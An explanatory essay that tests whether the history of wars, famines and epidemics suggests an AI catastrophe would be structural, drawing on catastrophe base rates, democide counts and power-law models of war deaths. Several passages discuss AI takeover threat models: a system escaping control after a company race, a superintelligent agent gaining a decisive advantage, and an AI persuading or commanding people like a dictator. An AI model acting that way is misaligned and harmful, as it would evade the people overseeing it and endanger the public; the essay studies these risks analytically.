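# Does the history of mass death suggest that AI catastrophe would be structural?

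## What does the argument from historical mass death claim?

A mass-death event is an event, or a linked series of events, that kills a substantial share of a population. Most of the largest in recorded history were wars, famines and epidemics, and none was the work of one malicious person acting alone. Some people argue that competition and failing institutions have caused most mass deaths so far, and that a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI) would probably come about the same way, through companies and states that race each other and cut corners on safety. They consider it less likely that a single AI system would turn on its makers.

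This reasoning depends on a distinction between structural and agential causes. A structural cause is a feature of incentives, competition or institutions that would have produced similar deaths with different people in the same positions. An agential cause is a decision by an identifiable person or group without which the deaths would probably not have happened. The reasoning also depends on the concept of a lone agent, which is a person or a single AI system that acts without needing the cooperation of many others. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

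1. The largest death tolls in history had structural causes.
2. No lone agent appears among the causes of those deaths.
3. The same kinds of institutions, mainly competing firms and states, will build and use AI.
4. So most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction from the work of writers with rather different aims.

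The two historical premises rely on counts such as the one in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher who wanted a numerical starting point for forecasts. The essay's strictest list covers events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and every event on it since 1500 was an epidemic, a war or a famine. Many had several causes. The worst epidemics struck people already weakened by famine, and changes in climate or political turmoil set off many of the epidemics and famines. The author concludes that anyone who wants fewer catastrophes should work on "systemic upstream causes" as well as immediate ones.

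That is close to premise 1, but it isn't the same claim. A drought and a ruler's decree can together cause a famine, and the decree is one person's decision. The essay also doesn't list genocides separately, because they often took place during wars whose death tolls already included them. This sensibly avoids counting the same deaths twice, but it means that the killings with the clearest intent are listed as war deaths. Sorting deaths by type of event doesn't show whether structure or decisions caused them. The step from "war, famine or epidemic" to "structural" and the remark that no lone agent appears on the list are both part of the reconstruction.

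Krueger (2023) defends the conclusion in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He classes the "large majority" of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) as structural, and compares it to climate change. He argues that reckless and negligent deployment is the default for any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders, unless regulation prevents it, and that most people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. This amounts to something like premise 3 and the conclusion, without the argument from historical death tolls.

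Krueger warns that a catastrophe can be "structural" in his sense and still be caused by out-of-control AI. For example, a race between companies might lead one of them to release a system that escapes control and kills people. The race would be a structural cause, even though the rogue system did the killing. So even if AI risk is mostly structural, a rogue AI could still be the main worry, and Krueger does not claim otherwise.

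### Accident, misuse and structure

The argument's vocabulary comes mostly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, such as by faking video to disrupt politics or turning small drones into bombs. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both ideas direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective on how a technology shapes the environment in which people compete and how that environment shapes the technology.

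Their example of an environment shaping a technology is the crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

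Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example of the opposite direction, in which a technology changes the environment. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence for premise 1.

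Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, gives the combustion engine as a broader illustration. He lists urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change among its consequences, and observes that it is hard to fault any one person or group for them, or to find one agent who could have averted the harm by acting differently. This fits climate change very well but blitzkrieg less well, because although engines made fast armoured invasion possible, particular people ordered the invasions.

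Dafoe contrasts this view with what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which focuses on one or a few AI agents with cognitive abilities far beyond those of humans. Such an agent might improve itself quickly and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He regards this scenario as sufficient but not necessary for an existential risk. AI might instead develop as a varied population of systems and services, or as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and either could do great harm without a dominant agent.

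The choice between these pictures affects what people should work on. Dafoe argues that if a single superintelligent agent is the main danger, effort should go to the few groups most likely to build one. If the danger is structural, effort should be spread across many fields, including the social sciences. He does not treat the pictures as rivals, though, and wants a mix of both approaches. Competition matters even in the superintelligence picture, because developers who believe the winner takes all have a strong incentive to cut back on safety.

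### The security dilemma

The best-known structural account of war is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures frighten the other into arming, which confirms the first side's fear. For example, two neighbouring states might both want only to be left alone. If one places missiles near the border to deter an attack, the other cannot tell whether they are meant for deterrence or a first strike, so it buys missiles too. Each state is then less safe than before, and in a crisis each has a reason to shoot first. Replacing either leader with an equally cautious one would change little.

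Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same pattern in computer networks. States already feel pressure to break into each other's systems pre-emptively, and AI could add to that pressure if it helps attackers more than defenders. They also suggest that if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles and submarines, a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate early in a crisis, even with purely defensive aims. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

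The dilemma supports the historical argument where wars grew out of mutual fear, but it explains much less about a war that one government wanted and planned. A count of war deaths includes both kinds, so the strength of premise 1 depends on the share of deaths from wars with structural causes, such as mutual fear.

### Base rates and the choice of past cases

The argument draws a conclusion about the future from premises 1 and 2, which are about the past. It starts as forecasters usually do, with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases. Eleven catastrophes since 1500 are counted as having killed 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year.

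The reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison, and there is usually more than one candidate. History looks reassuring if AI is classed with other new technologies. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* reckons that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of that size. But AI systems can also copy themselves, as pathogens do, and developers can train them to coordinate, as armies do. Things that replicate or coordinate have a much worse record. The essay gives weight to both classes and predicts that AI will raise the rate of catastrophes.

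Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, considers another class, made up of the other things that people have argued could cause extinction. One reason he gives against using it is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, would be "agential" and so probably more damaging than an accidental risk. The same worry applies to the argument from mass death, perhaps with more force. Every human-made catastrophe on record involved human institutions, because no other kind of agent was capable of organising one. These cases can show which human arrangements are deadly, but not how institutions compare with autonomous machines as a source of danger, since none of the cases involved an autonomous machine.

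History can also support a conclusion that only sounds structural. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in response to a public statement by AI scientists and executives that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They wrote that the history of technology "to date" points to the people who control technology, and use it to gather power and wealth, as a greater danger than the technology itself. They also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI could, and much sooner.

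In their essay, Lazar and colleagues clearly appeal to history against the rogue-AI picture, although they assert the historical pattern in one sentence and do not go through cases. But they emphasize individual people. If the problem is that particular executives hold too much power and use it badly, then different executives, or the same ones with less power, would produce different results. On a structural account, whoever held those positions would behave in much the same way. Lazar and colleagues also call for stronger institutions, so the essay contains both ideas, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

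### Lone agents and decisive agents

A similar confusion can arise within the argument itself. Premise 2 is that nobody killed millions without the cooperation of many others. A reader can easily mistake this for the claim that no individual's choices made the difference, but only the second claim would do much to support a structural conclusion.

Adolf Hitler needed an army, a party, a civil service and a railway system to fight a world war and murder Europe's Jews, and Mao Zedong needed a vast number of officials to reorganise Chinese farming. It may still be true that without Hitler's decisions there would have been no Holocaust and no European war on that scale, and that without Mao's the Chinese famine of 1959–61 would have been far smaller or would not have happened. If so, both men were decisive and those deaths had an agential cause, even though many other people took part.

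Someone can also act alone without being decisive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. One skier can start the slide alone, but on a slope that steep the next skier would have started it anyway. Their test for structure is whether the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. This tests whether the agent was decisive, regardless of how many people helped. They assume that many situations pass the test but do not show that the great wars and famines do.

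Dafoe himself gives individuals a large role in at least one episode. He writes that the most serious plan for international control of nuclear weapons, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. The episode was an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, not a catastrophe itself, and better advocates might still have failed. But it does suggest that a writer can take structure seriously and still think that a few people mattered a great deal.

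An AI system could be decisive without acting alone, a possibility that premise 2 appears to rule out but does not. It might persuade, pay or command large numbers of people, much as a dictator does. It would then not be a lone agent, so the historical record would be no reason to worry less about it.

### A kind of risk, or a side of every risk?

The conclusion that "most" AI risk is structural assumes that one can separate structural risks from others and compare the size of the two groups. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, disputes this. They treat structure mainly as a perspective that one can take on any risk. An accident may have structural causes, as the Uber crash did, and so may misuse, for instance when academic incentives push researchers to publish models that others then abuse. On this view, it makes no sense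 to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it. They allow that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as that person says so and accepts vague boundaries.

Krueger states a proportion while recommending this post as a primer. On a charitable reading, he means the looser category, risks caused mainly by incentives.

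Other writers are no more settled on how structural risk relates to other AI risks. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls it a distinct category but also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the literature, lists race dynamics and governance failure as subcategories alongside other dangers rather than as causes of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, centre their analysis on the older pair of misalignment (roughly, an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not want) and misuse. They discuss social factors at the end and call good governance essential.

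*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, gives the strictest definition. Under it, a harm is structural only if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The Uber crash would probably not count, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved a life. But Shah and colleagues also say that their areas of risk overlap and are not a categorisation. They leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply.

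The disagreement is partly about blame. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no one was at fault. Krueger agreed, but worried that talk of accidents makes it seem that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to distinguish an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does not. He agreed, however, that accident and misuse do not cover every case. For example, two countries might each use AI to try to win a war and unintentionally wipe out humanity in the crossfire.

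Clarke and Whittlestone's version of the question is easier to apply to history. Evidence can bear on whether different incentives or a different person in charge would have saved more lives in a famine, whereas asking whether the famine was "structural" tends to lead to an argument about labels.

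## Which events have killed the most people, and how often do they come?

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He compiled his catalogue from Wikipedia's lists of these kinds of events and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He also looked at technological disasters, but all of them killed far fewer people.

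The strict list, with its threshold of 1% within a decade, has 17 events. The essay lists 5 wars, 8 famines and 4 epidemics, but *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt's draft of the essay, names all 17 events and has 4 wars, 8 famines and 5 epidemics. The draft's count is safer to use because anyone can check it against the named events. The wars are the two world wars, the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China and the Qin wars that unified China in the third century BCE. All but one of the famines struck India or China. The epidemics are the plague of Justinian, the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and two outbreaks in sixteenth-century Mexico, one of smallpox and one of a disease called cocoliztli.

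### Rates since 1500

At the strict list's rate of about 2% a year, the chance of at least one such event in any 25 years is about 40%. There have been 51 events above the lower threshold of 0.1% since 1500, or roughly one a decade.

Steinhardt puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years (0.002 × 25 = 0.05). Only two events on the strict list killed that large a share, the Black Death (27% by his figures) and the plague of Justinian (15%), and both came before 1500. He extrapolated the 0.2% from the rate since 1500, using a pattern he found among events above 1%, where those ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare (a power law). A direct count gives two events in about 2,000 years, which is 0.1% a year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because it is hard to estimate a rate from only two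 events.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, measuring intensity as the share of humanity killed per year. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at between 0.27% and 1.9%, depending on the period. *Pandemic risk* cites a yearly risk of 0.5% to 1.0% for an influenza outbreak on the 1918 scale, from a model built for the insurance industry. These estimates roughly agree with Steinhardt's list, which has three epidemics above 1% since 1500, or about 0.6% a year.

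### Low and high estimates

Steinhardt gives one death toll for each event, but published estimates often differ by a factor of two or more. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study the statistics of extreme events, collected low and high estimates for wars and epidemics. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) covers 72 epidemics. Neither paper covers famines as such. For the Chinese famine of 1959–61, the low figure in the table is Steinhardt's, and the high one comes from *20th Century Democide*, the website of Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist who counted killings by governments. Dates and world populations are Steinhardt's, except for China's Three Kingdoms wars, which he does not list.

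| Event | Years | Type | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–53 | Epidemic | 75–200 | 17–44 |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–49 | Epidemic | 25–100 | 10–38 |
| Three Kingdoms wars | 220–80 | War | 36–40 | 18–20 |
| An Lushan Rebellion | 755–63 | War | 8–36 | 2.8–13 |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–20 | Epidemic | 17–100 | 0.9–5.4 |
| Second World War | 1939–45 | War | 48–85 | 2.1–3.7 |
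| Cocoliztli in Mexico | 1545–48 | Epidemic | 5–15 | 0.98–2.9 |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | Epidemic | 5–8 | 0.99–1.6 |
| Chinese famine | 1959–61 | Famine | 29–38 | 0.98–1.3 |
| First World War | 1914–18 | War | 15–18 | 0.8–1.0 |

The First World War, the 1918 influenza and, narrowly, the two Mexican epidemics fall below 1% at their low estimates. Without these four of the eleven events since 1500, the rate drops from 2% a year to about 1.3%. The Chinese famine is not among the 17 events because Steinhardt's figure of 29 million puts it just below 1%, but it would qualify under Rummel's figure of 38 million. The choice of estimate alone therefore keeps a famine that many people blame on one ruler off the strict list.

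The usual estimate of 13 million deaths in the An Lushan Rebellion may be far too high. Historians long based the toll on Chinese tax censuses, which recorded many fewer people after the rebellion than before. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the state may have lost the officials who did the counting, and that the true toll could be ten times smaller. That would be less than 0.5% of humanity. The figure for the Three Kingdoms probably deserves similar caution.

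The ranges for epidemics are also less reliable than their appearance in a scholarly paper suggests. Cirillo and Taleb took many of them from web lists, including Wikipedia's list of epidemics, which Steinhardt used too. Where the two sets of figures agree, that may be only because they come from the same source.

### What distorts the count

Only six of the 17 events fall in the seventeen centuries before 1500, and eleven in the five centuries since. Steinhardt thinks missing records explain much of this. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Chinese records are also skewed towards later periods. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* uses 5,338 records of epidemics in China, fewer than 5% of which date from before the Ming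 dynasty, which began in 1368. Better documentation may account for part of the later increase. There are no sources for wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived. But Cirillo and Taleb doubt that historians have missed a war that killed one or two million people in Europe, Asia or Africa. If they are right, the gaps affect the list of 85 more than the list of 17, at least for wars.

The size of an event also depends on what historians count as part of it. The term "Mongol invasions" covers many campaigns over two centuries, and Steinhardt's draft gives them a combined toll of 41 million, about 9% of humanity. His ten-year limit excludes them from the strict list, along with the European colonisation of the Americas (26 million) and the fall of China's Ming dynasty to the Qing (25 million), each of which took more than sixty years. Without some limit, any series of wars would count as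 a catastrophe if the period were long enough. But a limit of five or thirty years would be just as defensible, and would give a different list.

Steinhardt acknowledges that the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, appears twice among the 85, once as a war and once as a famine. There are probably other cases of double counting. His 33 wars include both the Second World War and the Second Sino-Japanese War of 1937–45, which was largely the same conflict in Asia. They also include the colonisation of the Americas, where most of the victims died of disease, and he lists separately the Mexican epidemics that killed many of them.

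The death toll of the Taiping Rebellion also depends on how one counts deaths from hunger and disease. The draft gives it 28 million deaths as a war, but 60 million when combined with the drought and famine of the same years. Cirillo and Taleb had the same problem with their data, because historians include famine deaths in the toll of some wars and count only direct military victims in others.

Because these events have mixed causes, giving each a single label is partly arbitrary. Famine caused the unrest that started the Taiping Rebellion, and the war then made hunger and disease worse. On the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate in Asia drove rodents from the mountains into populated areas, and they brought the disease with them. In Europe, colder weather led to famines that left people too weak to resist the disease. The Chinese epidemic records fit this pattern, as 611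 of them also mention famine and 564 mention drought.

### Killings by governments

Rummel sorted deaths by who was responsible for them. He coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. It includes deaths in labour camps and in famines that a government deliberately caused or ignored, but excludes soldiers killed in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994) he counted 169 million victims between 1900 and the late 1980s, about six times the number of military deaths. He later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million. The increase included 50 million from a new estimate for the European colonies and 38 million from the famine under Mao, which he had left out until he changed his mind about whether Mao's government intended it.

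Rummel attributed about two thirds of the 169 million deaths to four leaders. According to *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018), he attributed over 42 million to Joseph Stalin, nearly 38 million to Mao (not counting the famine), nearly 21 million to Hitler and over 10 million to Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader. Steinhardt's strict list is organized by event, so most of this pattern isn't visible there. It counts Hitler's victims mainly in the toll of the Second World War, where they might make up as much as 30% of the deaths. Many of Stalin's victims died outside the war, over decades, and aren't included in any event on the list.

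Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, complained that Rummel nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses. She lowered her own estimate of those killed under the Khmer Rouge to 1.2–1.3 million after reading a CIA demographic study. Rummel's figure for democide in Cambodia was 3.2 million, although it covers two decades and a wider class of killings. In his defence, she says that killers rarely keep honest records and that he did report ranges, and she thinks precise global figures are impossible. By her account, he inferred intent from outcomes, so any government action that led inevitably to death was likely to count. This avoids guessing at a dictator's thoughts, but it makes it hard to tell murder from disastrous policy.

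Rummel argued that unchecked power kills and that democracy prevents it, so he attributed the killing to institutions rather than to the leaders' personalities. Harff replies that such power permits mass murder without causing it, since many authoritarian governments never kill on this scale. In her view, the largest tolls came from attempts to remake a society according to an ideology. People who accept all of Rummel's figures can therefore disagree about whether the deaths had structural or agential causes.

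### The count without epidemics

Epidemics account for just over half of the deaths on Steinhardt's strict list, about 217 million out of 414 million. They fit neither a structural nor an agential label very well. Nobody decided to start the Black Death, and competition and institutions did not create the disease, although trade, conquest and troop movements have often helped diseases spread. A plague that would have struck under almost any institutions is poor evidence that bad institutions cause mass death.

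Without the epidemics, eight famines and four wars remain, with about 197 million deaths, more than a third of them from the Second World War. The rate since 1500 falls from about 2% a year to 1.5%. On Steinhardt's figures, none of the remaining events killed close to 10% of humanity. The An Lushan Rebellion killed the largest share, at 4.6%.

The premise that the largest death tolls had structural causes therefore depends on whether one counts events or deaths. If all eight famines were structural and all four wars were the work of particular leaders, structural causes would account for two thirds of the events but slightly less than half of the deaths. Both assumptions are too simple, and classifying the Second World War as structural would be enough to raise the structural share of deaths above half.

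### The fall since about 1960

At the 0.1% threshold, Steinhardt counts nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century. He counts only one of each in the second half, including the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and the Korean War, and only COVID-19 since then. He credits the decline in famines to better food production and storage, and hopes it will last. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, also found a downward trend in ten-year averages of deaths from disasters between 1900 and 2013.

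The fall may be smaller than it looks. Steinhardt suspects that better records inflate the count for 1850–1950, which would make the later calm seem more unusual than it is. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the past 500 years, and they reject the claim that war has declined. No event on the strict list has begun since 1945, but a gap that long would have about a one in five chance of occurring even if the rate were still 2% a year.

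The thresholds also affect which events count. An event had to kill about 1.7 million people to reach 0.1% of humanity in 1907, but nearly 8 million by 2019. Steinhardt's draft gives a death toll of about 42 million for HIV/AIDS since 1981, higher than its figure for the 1918 influenza. But HIV/AIDS killed too slowly to make the strict list, and its toll fell just short of 1% of humanity.

Epidemics could also become more frequent again. Marani and colleagues estimate from the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years. But environmental change is bringing people into contact with new animal diseases, and they calculate that if such diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would shrink to about 127 years.

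## What does the extreme unevenness of war deaths do to a base rate?

A base rate counts every event above its threshold equally, whether it killed 1% of humanity or 20%. This hides how much wars differ in deaths. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many, excluding civilians.

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied this pattern in the 1940s, using wars from 1820 onwards. He claimed that new wars break out at a constant average rate, regardless of how long ago the last one began (a Poisson process). He also claimed that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a war exceeding size x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power.

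The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Both held up well, although the power law fits only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For these wars he estimates an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. That exponent describes how common wars of a given size are. To get the chance that a war reaches at least size x, one subtracts 1 from it:

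P(at least x deaths) = (x / 7,061)^−0.53

The Second World War was about 2,356 times the size of the smallest war in the fit, which had 7,061 deaths. Since 2,356^−0.53 is about 0.016, a war that passes 7,061 deaths has about a 1.6% chance of becoming as large as the Second World War. The expected number of wars that large among the 51 in the fit is therefore 0.8, and there was one. Given the margin of error on the exponent, the chance could be anywhere between about 1% and 3%.

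On this curve, wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Wars that kill between 1 and 10 million people should therefore account for about three times as many deaths, on average, as wars that kill between 100,000 and 1 million. In Steinhardt's catalogue, events ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare, so the two ranges would account for roughly the same number of deaths.

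Clauset illustrates the pattern by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants didn't exist.

### Why the average misleads

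The 38 wars between states since 1946 killed an average of about 93,000 people each in battle. Adding the Second World War raises the average to about 517,000. If war deaths follow a power law with an exponent below 2, they have no finite mean, and the average tends to keep rising as more wars enter the data, mostly in jumps when a very large war is added. A count of wars above a moderate death toll is much steadier, because even an enormous war adds only one to the count.

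The true mean can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb, who ran into this problem in their data on 565 conflicts, stretched the scale of death tolls so that a war that killed everyone would lie at infinity. They fitted a curve on the stretched scale and converted the result back into deaths. The resulting average, which they call the "shadow mean", includes wars that the curve allows but that have never happened.

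When deaths are scaled to today's population, conflicts in the data that killed at least 145,000 people averaged 17.7 million deaths. The shadow mean, which allows for wars larger than any in the data, is 36.9 million. The ratio of the shadow mean to the ordinary average changes with the threshold and the treatment of the data, but it is estimated to be at least 1.5. The ordinary average therefore probably understates how deadly wars are in the long run.

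The size of the correction is much less certain. Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve implies that more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars deadlier, relative to population, than any on record, and nobody can check the curve in that range. To test whether the heavy tail depended on a few cases, they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts and repeated this 100,000 times. In more than 99% of trials, the fit still implied an infinite mean. The exceptions were trials that removed mostly the very largest conflicts, such as the world wars.

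### Has war declined?

There have been few large wars between states since 1945, and scholars call this period the long peace. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, sees it as part of a long decline in violence. Those who agree with him usually credit democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, argued in *Only the Dead* that war has persisted. Clauset (2018) asked in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* whether the long peace could be luck.

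To find out, he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes. He kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. But 62% of his simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003. He estimates that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically significant.

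Clauset's test is weaker evidence for a constant risk than it may seem. Large wars were about half as frequent after 1940 as before, and if that drop reflected a real change, the test would take generations to detect it. Clauset accepts that he can't rule out a change, although he thinks a dramatic one would have shown up.

Clauset also estimates a 43% chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War, if the pattern of wars has not changed. That estimate depends heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of the 95 wars that was that large. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so one such war in 95 implies a chance of about 42% per century. The fitted power law gives about 37%.

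Other methods give different answers. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found that the statistics of battle deaths shifted in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. The shifts around 1910 and 1950 bracket the world wars, which fits the idea that those decades were unusually violent at least as well as the idea that the later peace is unusual. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no noticeable decline in the severity of wars in raw battle deaths. After adjusting for changes in people's risk of dying in a war, it finds that a decline is more likely than not for a broad range of war sizes.

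Much of the dispute is about whether to divide deaths by population. Pinker does, which makes old wars look deadlier. Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. That is a good objection if the aim is to understand what produces wars, but estimating the chance that a war kills a given share of humanity requires dividing by population.

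The two sides could both be right. Suppose Richardson's law holds in absolute numbers and has never changed. As the world's population grew, the number of deaths equal to 1% of humanity rose from about 18 million in 1914 to 72 million in 2015. On the fitted curve, the chance that a war with at least 7,061 battle deaths reaches that threshold in battle deaths fell from about 1.6% to 0.75%. A base rate that measures wars by the share of humanity killed would fall by about half, even though states had become no more peaceful.

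### How wars become large

A power law describes how unevenly deaths are spread across wars but doesn't explain why. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for an explanation in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, because it lasts a long time or because the fighting intensifies. The researchers measured changes in intensity with an escalation factor, which is one year's deaths divided by the previous year's. Guatemala's civil war killed about 2,000 people a year for most of the war but 10,000 a year for a short time in the early 1980s. A rise from 2,000 to 10,000 in one year is a factor of 5, and a return to 2,000 the next year is a factor of 0.2.

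These factors multiply. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and the annual toll then doubles each year, it kills 15,000 in four years, compared with 4,000 if the toll stays the same.

Clauset and colleagues found that fighting was about as likely to intensify as to subside. Each additional year brought roughly a 10% risk that deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Civil wars tended to calm down after years with more than 500 deaths, but even very large wars between states were as likely to grow as to shrink. When the researchers simulated wars using only starting intensity and length, they got too few large wars between states. When they added escalation, the simulated sizes came close to those of the 95 real wars since 1823.

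They conclude that large wars become large because they escalate. The evidence is good for civil wars but thinner for wars between states. Only 18 wars between states in the yearly data lasted more than a year, so the simulations use escalation factors from civil wars. The simulations also multiply the starting intensity by 20, and the best-fitting version in the main analysis applies two escalation factors per year. The yearly data begin in 1946, so the escalation measurements exclude both world wars.

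*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) links the distribution of war sizes to the sizes of individual violent events within each war, which also roughly follow a power law. If several mechanisms can produce a similar curve, the curve is poor evidence for any one of them.

If any war can grow tenfold, and the odds have stayed the same for two centuries, escalation may seem to be a structural cause and individual leaders may seem to matter little. Clauset leans towards this view. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes him as saying that human agency is critical to specific events in the history of war, but that the international system limits what individuals or coalitions can change in the long run.

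Clauset and colleagues' model leaves out the reasons for a war, the two sides' strategies and the context. Their simulations draw each escalation factor at random, but in a real war it may result from someone's decision. Deaths in Afghanistan, for example, fell from around 30,000 a year to around 5,000 after the Soviet government withdrew its troops. For the First World War, the researchers point to a structural cause, the alliances that spread the fighting across Europe. The model would treat both cases the same way. The researchers suggest that escalation may come from commitment problems, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a deal, but they leave this for future research.

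A steady rate also doesn't show that individuals don't matter. The number of murders in a large country may change little from year to year, but individuals still commit them. If reckless leaders came to power at a steady rate, wars could follow Richardson's law even though each of the largest depended on one person's decisions. The differences between murderers mostly average out, so a criminologist can explain the total without knowing who any of them were. Wars don't average out in this way, because a single war can kill more people than all the others combined.

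### How one war can reverse the result

The 38 wars between states since 1946 killed about 3.5 million people in battle, roughly a fifth as many as the Second World War. Suppose all 38 had structural causes. Structure then accounts for 100% of the battle deaths in these 39 wars if the Second World War also had structural causes, but 18% if it was Hitler's doing.

Better research on the 38 smaller wars would hardly affect the share of deaths. One could avoid the sudden jump by dividing the Second World War's deaths between the two kinds of cause, but the result would then depend mostly on how one divided them. The claim that most war deaths had structural causes is therefore largely a claim about one or two wars, and it needs historical evidence about those wars. Even if historians agreed on what caused them, so few cases would be a weak guide to the causes of the next very large war.

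### From past wars to human extinction

The same curve also gives an estimate of the chance that a war kills everyone. When the curve is fitted to wars between states, a war with at least 7,061 battle deaths has a 0.06% chance of reaching 8 billion. There have been about 28 such wars per century, which makes the risk about 1.7% per century. But this estimate extends the curve to almost 500 times the size of the largest war on record. And because the data cover only battle deaths, reaching 8 billion would require everyone on Earth to die in battle. Stephen Clare used a similar curve and put the risk of extinction from war between 2023 and 2099 at 0.95%.

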